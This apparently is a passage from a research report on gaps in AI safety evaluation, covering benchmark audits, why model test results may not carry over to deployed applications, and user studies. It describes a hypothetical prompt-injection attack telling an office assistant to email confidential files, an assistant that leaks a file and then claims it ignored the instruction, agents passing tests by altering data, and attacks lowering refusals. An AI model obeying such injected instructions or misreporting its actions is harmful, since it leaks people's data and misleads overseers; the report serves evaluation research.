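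The hospital's note-taking assistant could easily fall into one of these gaps. Even if it appeared in the data, the developer might see only that the model had written a document. The records would not show whether the doctor corrected the note or whether a patient came to harm, so the developer can use them to weight uses by their share of traffic, but not to estimate how often those uses cause harm.

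A small percentage of use can also amount to a great many messages. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study were about relationships or personal reflection. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the daily total in its title, and 1.9 per cent of that is more than 47 million messages. If even a few of these came from people in crisis, it would be a serious mistake for an evaluator to ignore the topic because of its small share.

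### How the combinations multiply

A model may do the same task well in one setting and badly in another, so tests need to cover settings as well as tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) counts 5,806 tasks involving a computer in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Testing each task in 20 languages, for three groups of users and with two sets of tools, would involve 696,720 combinations. Ten test cases for each combination would come to almost seven million. O\*NET lists only work, so this total leaves out personal uses such as recipes, homework and questions about insomnia.

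Evaluators don't need to test all of these combinations, because many never occur and many others will give much the same result. Varying one factor at a time takes far fewer tests. For instance, evaluators can test every task in English and then a few standard tasks in the other languages. But this can miss failures that appear only when factors combine. A note-taking assistant might record drug names correctly in English and handle ordinary conversation well in Polish, yet get drug names wrong in Polish.

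Combining types of output creates the same difficulty. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. Testing the caption and the picture separately would find nothing wrong with either.

### Four audits of the existing tests

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University published HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, an early attempt at systematic coverage. They ran many models on the same set of tasks and measured qualities such as fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy. Other researchers have since collected existing tests and checked what they cover.

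Weidinger and colleagues examined how far existing tests cover harms from generative AI. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers and outsiders report about social effects. Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market.

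| Audit | Material | List it was checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Safety evaluations that the group knew of by 10 October 2023 | Six areas of harm, types of output, three layers of evaluation |
| Prandi and colleagues | 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks | 13 capabilities and nine propensities |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developer reports issued at release and 248 sources published afterwards | Seven kinds of social impact |
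| Wang and colleagues | 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks | 1,016 occupations and 41 work skills |

These audits counted tests, questions, reports or tasks. None calculated the share of expected harm that tests cover, which would be much harder.

### Which harms have tests

In 2023, most safety tests were for text. Weidinger and colleagues looked for published results of evaluations applied to generative AI systems, and 75 per cent of the evaluations they found examined text output. Only four examined audio and none examined video, although systems that produced convincing speech and music already existed. Tests were particularly scarce for information hazards such as privacy leaks, for harms to human autonomy, and for social and environmental harms.

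Even when a harm has many tests, they could leave large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text and 14 dealt with gender and occupation. The group warned that the number of tests cannot show whether they cover a harm adequately. But nobody can currently evaluate a harm that has no tests.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in academic work. The researchers collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 papers, and about 90 per cent of them concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. More than half of the measures examined the model itself, while about a quarter examined how users interact with its output.

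Both reviews cover material collected up to 2023 or early 2024, so they are now mainly useful as history. They also only list tests that exist, so they cannot show whether a developer ran any of them before releasing a particular model.

### What "zero coverage" means in Bench-2-CoP

The benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined contain no questions about three capabilities that could help a model escape human control. The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five widely used benchmarks whose questions might bear on the Code of Practice. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. They used a language model to sort all the questions by subject, after comparing its labels with experts' labels on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance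 and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The large numbers of questions make the benchmarks' coverage of a subject look better than it is. More than 88,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, the set of undergraduate-level questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Picking the wrong date in a multiple-choice question is therefore treated the same as making up a source.

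The totals for broader risks are even less reliable. The researchers assigned each subject to one or more of the four main risks in the Code, and found that 88.2 per cent of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. Nearly all of those were about hallucination or bias, and only 642 tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. Loss of control had 844 relevant questions, but 813 of them were about misalignment. Most of those were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which do not test whether a model would obey an instruction to stop.

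The zero counts are accurate, but they apply only to these six benchmarks. Other evaluations address this kind of risk, including METR's work on Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's simulated version of ExploitGym. The choice of benchmarks also lowered some of the other counts. For example, the six benchmarks leave out SecureBio's biological tests, which the researchers' own survey of company documents lists as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

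The six benchmarks also all consist of questions with answers, a format that makes it hard to test whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor. Such a test requires an environment in which the model can act and has something to hide. A search through the questions was therefore likely to find few or no tests of this behaviour, however much testing developers were doing elsewhere.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that the gap in compliance remains because these evaluations are often confidential and are not part of a standard public system. Outsiders cannot repeat a confidential test or use it to compare two developers. However, the audit supports a narrower conclusion than "zero coverage" suggests, which is that a company's published scores on these benchmarks cannot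 show that it has assessed loss of control.

### What developers report about social effects

Developers publish much less detail about social effects than outside researchers do. Reuel and colleagues scored both kinds of report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the report had no evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside researchers' reports averaged 2.64.

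Part of this difference probably comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies nearly always reported something about it, while a developer's report received a 0 for every subject it left out. The comparison shows that independent studies of bias tend to be more detailed than the bias sections of developers' reports, but not that outsiders examine a typical model more thoroughly across all seven subjects.

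The changes over time are easier to interpret because they compare developers' reports with one another. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Scores for bias also fell over the whole period, but they rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Only 11 models came out in that third quarter, so the rise may not last. Just 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

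A low score can mean that a developer did not run a test, or that it ran one and did not publish the results. The audit therefore measures public evidence of testing, and developers may have run more tests than they reported. The scores also do not measure how good a test was, since a developer could describe a poor test in full and receive a 3.

The researchers also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Apollo Research, because these covered subjects outside the study's scope, such as biological security. This was reasonable for a study of social effects, but it means the study's averages don't represent safety testing as a whole. They omit the tests that mattered most in the decisions on Opus 5.5 and Astra.

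### Which kinds of work the benchmarks represent

Benchmarks for AI agents are heavily weighted towards programming. Wang and colleagues used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to occupations and skills in O\*NET. To save money, they sampled each large benchmark until new tasks added little, which left 10,288 tasks. In a manual check of 90 matches, people agreed with the model about 90 per cent of the time.

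Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families (56.5 per cent) and 35 of its 41 skills (85.4 per cent). This coverage is unweighted, so a few matching tasks can be enough to count a whole job family as covered.

Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more areas of work. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covered 47.8 per cent of the areas, while WebShop, a simulation of online shopping with 12,251 tasks, covered 8.7 per cent. Another thousand shopping tasks would make WebShop larger, but they would not test how an agent handles a contract.

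The imbalance was greater when the researchers counted the tasks in each area. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of the tasks and law for 0.3 per cent, although 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but employed only 7.6 per cent of US workers. A disproportionate share of the tasks also involved two skills, finding information and working with computers, while few required agents to deal with people.

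Whether this emphasis on programming is a fault depends on how tasks are weighted. Anthropic reports that computing and mathematics account for roughly 30 per cent of Claude's use and about 4 per cent of US employment. Benchmarks full of programming therefore match Claude's use much better than they match the labour market. They match consumer use of ChatGPT poorly, since programming was 4.2 per cent of messages in the 2025 study. The benchmarks have too few management tasks relative to both US employment, of which management makes up 7 per cent, and Claude sessions, of which it makes up 4 per cent.

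Weighting by employment is sensible for finding out which jobs agents could eventually help with, while weighting by traffic is better for judging whether the tests reflect present use. Neither weighting measures danger, and most of these benchmarks test whether an agent can complete a task, so an agent that passes every management task might still leak a confidential salary list while doing them.

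### What a covered task can leave unchecked

The test for a relevant and realistic task may still miss the most important error. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined the 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data, for example by making up records, and still pass every test.

In one task, an agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users from a file to a storage service. Six tests check, for example, whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original. The researchers wrote three scripts that altered the data. All three passed the six tests and failed only when the researchers added one check on the contents.

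In the coverage formula, this task would count as fully tested. A better calculation would replace the 1 with the fraction of serious failures that the test can detect. In the earlier example, if the tests detected half the failures in the uses they covered, the covered share of expected harm would fall from about 15 to about 8 per cent. Few evaluators know this fraction, but they can estimate it as Hua and colleagues did, by planting errors and seeing which the tests catch.

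A hospital could easily apply the same check to its evaluation of the note-taking assistant. It could remove a drug allergy from a good note, or change a dose, and see whether the score fell. If the score stayed the same, the evaluation would miss such errors even with thousands more test consultations.

### Why the gaps persist

Evaluators tend to test what they can score easily. Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on programming largely to convenience, since a computer can often check whether code works. A good management decision is harder to recognise because the goals may be unclear and the results may take months to appear. Among social effects, developers and outsiders reported most consistently on sensitive content, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that it received more attention partly because people knew better how to measure it.

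Good tests also take a lot of expert work. Tasks written by people, like those in GDPval, often combine more skills than computer-generated tasks, but experts must write and check them. Anthropic's exercise on protecting crops needed five teams of specialists and covered only one scenario. A representative of a non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that the organization lacked the research staff to evaluate social effects.

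Because a new test costs so much, evaluators reuse old ones. In the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied, one benchmark, BBQ, supplied about 96 per cent of the questions on bias. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics and reflects a mainly Western idea of discrimination. A developer could improve its model's BBQ score without knowing whether the model was fair to people in, say, India, where caste may matter more than some of those nine characteristics.

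Commercial incentives also influence what developers test and publish. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Another said companies published nothing about the environment because they did not want to look bad. The researchers interviewed only ten people, mostly from Europe and North America, so the interviews suggest possible motives but don't show how common they are.

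Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps, but they mostly study prominent American models, followed by Chinese ones, so less popular models get little scrutiny. They can test a model for bias through its public interface, but they need the developer's help to find out how much electricity it used for training or what it paid its data labellers.

Even with better incentives and more money, evaluators would still miss the uses that appear only after release. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages devoted to making, analysing or finding multimedia rose to 7.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. An evaluator using traffic figures from March would have given these uses too little weight.

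Some uses are also seasonal. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. An evaluator who weighted uses by their frequency during a week in May would have treated tax advice as a minor use, even though many people need it at the same time and have only a day to correct a mistake.

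## Why a model's result may not hold for an application built on it

When a developer tests how well a model summarises medical notes, the result applies to the version of the model and the instructions, tools and filters used in the test. A hospital's note-taking assistant may contain the same model, but the software firm that built the assistant has changed most of the instructions, tools and filters. A list of tested uses could therefore show medical notes as covered even though nobody has tested the assistant that the doctors use.

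### What a deployer changes

Deployers write instructions that go to the model with every request. Many add retrieval, in which the system searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. They connect tools, such as a calendar or a prescribing system, and decide what the model may do with them. They also add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Some fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from their own field, and most eventually have to decide whether to move to a new version. Any of these changes can reduce or increase a risk, or create one that the model alone did not have.

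| Change | How it could make the note-taking assistant safer | How it could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell it to list every allergy | Tell it to keep notes short, so that it leaves details out |
| Retrieved documents | Give it the patient's actual record | Give it an outdated record, or another patient's |
| Tools and permissions | Let it look up doses instead of relying on memory | Let it save a wrong dose directly in the record |
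| Filters | Block a note that contains an impossible dose | Delete a necessary mention of an overdose |
| Further training | Teach it the hospital's abbreviations | Weaken its refusals |
| Model version | Correct old mistakes | Introduce mistakes in notes it used to write correctly |

A model in a chat window may state a wrong dose, but an application that can edit patient records may also save that dose in one. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes how the effects of one fault can change with the application. A model that invents historical facts in a chat may invent a refund policy when it answers customers, and may pay out the wrong refund once it can process payments.

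### Evidence transfer

In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) of Microsoft examine when a deployer may rely on a model's test results. They argue that an application can share a model's tendency but show it at a different rate from the one evaluators measured, and that a rate judged acceptable for the model may not be acceptable for the application.

Suppose a model leaves out the word "not" in one medical summary in 1,000, turning "not allergic to penicillin" into "allergic to penicillin". The hospital's assistant probably has the same tendency, but it works from conversations recorded in noisy rooms, so it might make the mistake in one note in 100. If the software firm adds a program that compares each note with the recording, the mistake might reach only one saved note in 10,000. The test of the model was accurate, but it does not show which of these error rates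 applies to the hospital.

To argue that a result carries over, the firm would have to list what the two configurations share and what has changed, then explain how the failure happens and whether any of the changes affect that process. Noisy recordings could affect it, because the model may never receive the word "not", but a new colour scheme for the interface would not. The firm should also state which later changes would require a new test.

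Palia and colleagues want deployers to report separately whether the application inherits a risk, whether its safeguards work and whether the earlier evidence still applies. Otherwise a good result on one question can hide a bad result on another. For instance, the checking program might work perfectly on English recordings when nobody has tested the model or the program in Polish.

They wrote a position paper, not an empirical study. It draws on their professional experience and on earlier research. Its twelve examples, which range from coding to shopping, are illustrations, not incidents they observed. They did not measure how often results fail to carry over. They also propose a form for recording such arguments, but nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

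### An office assistant that reads files and sends email

In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, hoping that a model reading it will follow them. In a hypothetical test, a developer gives its model 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, and the model follows the instructions in 20 of them, a failure rate of 2 per cent. A company then turns the model into an office assistant that can read employees' files and send email.

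The score is still useful to the company. The 20 failures show that the model sometimes treats the contents of a document as instructions, so the company should assume that the assistant will too. If another model failed 30 per cent of the time on the same test, the company would have a good reason to try this one first. It could also test the assistant on the 20 documents that the model failed on.

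But the company cannot tell from the score how often the assistant will obey hidden instructions. The assistant may have to read long email threads instead of short test documents, and its own instructions may urge it to finish its tasks. Attackers can also study this particular product. The score also doesn't measure the consequences, because the model in the test had no confidential files and no way to send any.

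Suppose that outsiders send the company 500 such documents a month, each telling the assistant to email a confidential file to an outside address:

| Assistant | Instructions obeyed | Files sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys 2%, as the model did, and sends email freely | 10 | 10 |
| Obeys 10% and sends email freely | 50 | 50 |
| Obeys 10%, but staff must approve outside emails and stop nine in ten | 50 | 5 |

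The last assistant obeys hidden instructions five times as often as the first but leaks half as many files. Going by the model's score, the company would have expected too few failures and, in the last case, too many leaks. Studies with human users would be needed to test whether staff would really stop nine emails in ten.

The company must check whether a confidential file has reached somebody who should not have it. Palia and colleagues distinguish between what a model claims, what it asks a tool to do, what the tool reports and what has actually changed. For email, they would check the message's contents, its recipient and whether it was delivered. The assistant might send the file and then claim to have ignored a hidden instruction, in which case a tester who read only its answers would miss the leak. If a filter blocked the assistant's attempt to send the file, a tester who counted only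 attempts would record a leak that never happened.

The tester therefore has to inspect the mail system after each test, and to run the tests with dummy files and test accounts so that no real data leaks. If the assistant can also share links or send calendar invitations, the tester has to check those too. The tester must also know what the user asked for, since sending a contract to an outside lawyer may be a leak or may be what the user wanted.

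The test also needs ordinary requests, because an assistant that did nothing would never leak a file. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which sets out a method for comparing models within a particular application, recommends running "null agents" through the evaluation. If an agent that does nothing scores well, the evaluator needs to change the test.

### What happens when researchers add tools

Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when they have tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and versions in which the model had tools that could, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. The models refused 44 to 76 per cent of the chat requests. With tools available and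 no extra pressure in the wording, they made unsafe tool calls for 10 to 52 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat.

Command R 7B had the lowest figure partly because it tends not to use tools at all. It used a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A deployer would probably try to make the model use tools more often, so its low figure is less reassuring than it looks.

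The experiment may exaggerate the effect of tools, because the tool versions named the tools to use and so differed in wording from the chat versions. The researchers also checked only the models' tool calls. In a real application, access controls might have blocked some of them.

They also looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. This activity was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool, so the weaker activity explains only part of the problem.

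*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, including leading commercial ones. Every model refused harmful requests less often when it had tools, and the average rate of failure to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, and its rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent.

### The same model in different systems

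An application can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing the model's weights. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five existing systems for scientific work. These systems add instructions, databases, specialist software and repeated calls to the model. The researchers sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model, both alone and inside each system. They made each request three times and counted the request as a failure if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

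For plain requests, putting a model inside a system changed its failure rate by between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 70. GPT-5.2 failed on 2 per cent of requests by itself, 72 per cent inside a system called DrugAgent, and 2 per cent inside another system, STELLA.

The researchers also used an automated attacker that adapted its requests to the model's answers. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attacker got a harmful answer from each model, both alone and in two of the systems.

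| Model | Alone | In CACTUS | In DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 36 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10 | 66 | 28 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2 | 24 | 8 |

These results also show why an application needs a new test when its model is upgraded. On its own, GPT-5.5 resisted the attacker far better than GPT-5.2. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 also made DrugAgent safer, although by much less. But it raised the failure rate in CACTUS from 36 to 60 per cent, so a team that upgraded CACTUS because GPT-5.5 scored so well on its own would have made the application less safe against this attacker.

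Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the systems caused these changes. A difference of 2 percentage points is a single request, and they ran the adaptive attack only once. They used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers, so no chemist confirmed that the harmful answers were correct. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 60 per cent.

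### New instructions and retrieved documents

Safety reminders in a model's instructions can greatly reduce unsafe tool calls, but how much they help depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, given a neutral description of its role, made unsafe tool calls for 25 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. When the instructions included safety reminders, the figure fell to 3 per cent. For Mistral 7B, the same kind of reminder lowered the figure only from 25 to 23 per cent.

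Instructions that encouraged the use of tools raised Mistral's figure to 49 per cent and Command R's from 8 to 18 per cent, but the other three models did slightly better than with the neutral description. Each of these percentages is based on at most 128 requests, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. A deployer that copied another company's safety instructions would still have to test them on its own model.

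Retrieval can also make a model refuse less often. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models with retrieval mostly refused fewer requests than the same models without it. On tests of bias, some refused even less often than versions deliberately altered to remove refusals. The proposed explanation is that instructions to search, fetch and summarise push the model towards finishing the task. If that is right, a deployer could make a model less cautious just by giving it such tasks.

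### Further training and compression

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and it can weaken a model's refusals even when all the training examples are harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) started with six small models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They trained copies of each on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, in nine languages and with various settings, which gave them 357 models. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language used for fine-tuning.

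The extra training had different effects in different languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell after training in other languages. A Brazilian company that tested its customised model only in English might therefore have concluded that the training had made it safer.

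The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, complied with fewer harmful requests after most of the training, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, which suggests it had simply become worse. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in safety. The researchers used fairly aggressive training settings, which may have enlarged the effects, but a milder setting also changed the results.

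The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to reproduce. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the training procedure. A deployer should therefore test the exact model it intends to use, since another model with nearly identical training may behave differently.

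Companies that run a model on their own hardware often save memory by storing its weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. They may then check only whether the answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough, using 51 configurations of six models, none much larger than 7 billion parameters. In ten configurations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while answer quality stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the ten used two popular 4-bit methods, which accounted for only 11 of the 51 configurations.

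Kadadekar's study, a single-author preprint that used language models as judges, tested small models, so its percentages may not apply to larger models. The direction of the effect can also vary. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes strengthens a model's refusals by accident, which could make an application safer or lead it to reject legitimate requests.

### When a model's result does carry over

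Some results still hold after a change, so a small software firm need not repeat every test, which it would have neither the experts nor the money to do. Evidence that a model can do something usually carries over better than evidence that it won't. OpenAI's experts got Astra to build a working attack on a well-protected browser, so a deployer should assume that an application with similar tools can do the same unless its safeguards prevent it. Gupta and colleagues found that a refusal in chat is much weaker evidence about what the application will do.

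A model's results also hold for an application when the change is too slight to affect the behaviour being tested. In Kadadekar's tests, the three mildest forms of compression changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points in every model. STELLA likewise left the results for plain requests almost unchanged with all four GPT models. But the adaptive attacker's success rate was 52 percentage points higher when GPT-5.5 was inside STELLA. A deployer could have relied on the model's result for plain requests, but not for adaptive attacks.

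Broad comparisons between models may still hold when tools are added. In the tests with images and text, open-weight models failed on 40.7 per cent of harmful requests without tools and commercial models on 22.1 per cent. With tools, the figures were 47.7 and 26.3 per cent. A deployer can reasonably use such results to choose a few models to try, but the CACTUS example shows that the model that performs best alone may not perform best in the application.

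Some safety measures work on models other than the one researchers designed them for. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) describes measures that were based on the failures of one small open-weight model and then reduced risk in 13 agent systems from seven model families. All the tests used the same simulated environment and tools, so they are evidence that the measures transfer between models, but not that they transfer from, say, office work to medicine.

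A deployer can check whether a model's results carry over to its application without repeating every test. Lee and colleagues recommend testing both the application and the model on its own. The software firm could do this with a sample of the developer's test questions. If the two sets of results agree, the firm has some reason to trust the developer's other results on the same kind of behaviour. If only the application fails, something the firm added is probably at fault.

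### What developers must tell deployers

A deployer needs to know which configuration the developer tested in order to compare it with its own application. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their obligations under the Act.

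Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. They include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable-use policy. The developer must also describe the model's architecture, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the data used for training and testing. Developers can still protect their trade secrets.

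The list does not include evaluation results. Article 53 separately requires developers to document how they tested the model and what they found, but they must give this information only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. The duty to explain a model's limitations may in practice require a developer to share some results with other companies, but the Act does not specify which results. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

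In the hospital example, the developer's duty is to the software firm, so the hospital depends on what the firm passes on. To judge whether a result applies to the assistant, the firm and the hospital would need to know which instructions and tools the developer used in its tests and whether its filters were on. For example, Anthropic's tests of a copy without safeguards are good evidence of what the underlying model can do but poor evidence of how often the public version refuses.

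Context also matters for the developer's own tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which reports on workshops that the AI Office organised, explains that an evaluation must account for who can access the model and how the developer has integrated it into a platform. Otherwise, the evaluation may reveal little about the risk.

### Who can test the application

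The software firm can test the finished assistant with its real instructions and tools, and the hospital can supply patient records and staff. If they lack any of the skills needed, they can give an outside testing company access. Rismani and colleagues point out that evaluators need to establish which part of a product each test examines, and who is responsible for it, when many organisations supply the parts.

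The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published by IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, gives deployers methods for testing five risks before an application goes live. It also discusses how to decide what score is good enough. Singapore AISI suggests treating some failures as unacceptable, so that the deployer must fix and retest the application whenever one occurs. For other failures, the deployer can compare the application with an earlier version, similar products or human performance. The hospital might treat any omitted allergy as unacceptable, but accept clumsy sentences if the doctors' own notes were no better.

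Singapore has also tried out application testing with companies. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025 and released its findings that May, according to *AI Assurance Roundtable* by the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to IMDA. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications included chatbots, translation tools and document summarisers.

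Most of the deployers wanted to test accuracy, compliance with their industry's rules, and whether the output was offensive or otherwise unsafe. The tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks that developers use in release decisions would have addressed few of these concerns, even if their results had carried over perfectly to the deployers' applications.

The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications open to the public. They needed questions that suited each application, and AI Verify Foundation reports that 13 of the 17 participants had serious trouble finding the right test data. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but staff had to add new labels before a computer could use the records for testing.

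Changi's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks for patients. The hospital first planned to compare the final summary and recommendation with an expert's version. The testing firm SoftServe added a check of the facts the model extracted from the reports. It also used a simple program to work out what the medical guideline recommended from those facts. If a recommendation was wrong, the tester could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

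Almost every tester also used language models to grade some answers. The pilot found that such grading needs careful supervision by subject experts. A standard measure of a summary's quality might give every fact equal weight, although one wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless. Another common measure, "faithfulness", can mean either that the source supports a statement or only that the source does not contradict it. Under the looser meaning, a note-taking assistant could invent an allergy that the record never mentioned and still pass.

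The pilot shows that applications can be tested, but its participants were organisations willing to work with specialists. Almost all the applications were already in production, so the tests came too late to inform the decisions to launch them.

Few companies publish safety tests of their AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Only four had system cards specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. By contrast, nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks.

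The four system cards all came from companies that train their own models. Most of the other companies built their agents on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers do publish safety tests. But a buyer who relied on those tests would be assuming that a model's results hold for an agent built on it, and the experiments cast doubt on that assumption. Staufer and colleagues see one advantage in this dependence on a few models, because evaluators can concentrate on them. A fault found in one of these models is worth checking for in every agent that uses it.

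Responsibility can be unclear even when a company offers safeguards. For example, HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses configure their own agents, so HubSpot cannot anticipate every use. Those businesses also have no way to inspect the underlying model. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the product's security, but it did not publish the methods or results.

The Index records what companies have published, so some may have run tests they kept private. The researchers invited all the companies to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index also excludes agents made for a single field, such as the hospital's note-taking assistant, so it cannot show whether companies test those more thoroughly.

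## How results change when people use the model

A software firm can test its finished application thoroughly without including the people who will use it. For example, it might run the hospital's note-taking assistant on 500 recorded consultations and count the errors in the notes, but not learn whether a doctor would notice them. Tests that include people, which Weidinger and colleagues place in the human-interaction layer, can give very different results from tests of the model alone.

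### What a test without users leaves out

In a benchmark, the evaluator writes the question and usually includes everything the model needs to answer it. A person with a problem has to work out what to ask, and may leave out the most important fact. The person then has to understand the answer, decide whether to believe it, and act on it, but the benchmark score measures only the model's performance.

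Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of users give a model the facts it needs, that the model then answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of the people who get a correct answer act on it. If nobody succeeds any other way, 34 per cent of users (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6) do the right thing. A model that always answered correctly when given the facts would raise this only to 36 per cent. If the application asked better questions, so that 90 per cent of users supplied the necessary facts, the figure would be 51 per cent with the same model.

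People can also do better than the model alone, because they may reject a bad answer, ask again or look elsewhere. An evaluator therefore can't account for users just by lowering a benchmark score.

### Medical advice for the public

In a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues tested whether language models helped members of the public make medical decisions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which argues against letting language models make clinical decisions unsupervised, reports the study's main figures. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people to work with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or without AI.

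The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of the medical scenarios when the researchers gave them a complete description. When people had to describe the problem in conversation, the figure was below 34.5 per cent. The people who used a model did no better than the control group. Without that group, the study could not have shown whether the models helped people.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes the drop in performance to the way benchmarks present a case. In a benchmark, a clinician has already gathered and ordered the facts before the model receives them. When a member of the public uses the model, it has to find out what is missing, and the paper argues that the models had enough knowledge to ask but no objective that made them do so. This is plausible, but the headline figures can't show how much was lost at each step. Some people may have received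 the right answer and ignored it, in which case more questions from the model would not have helped them.

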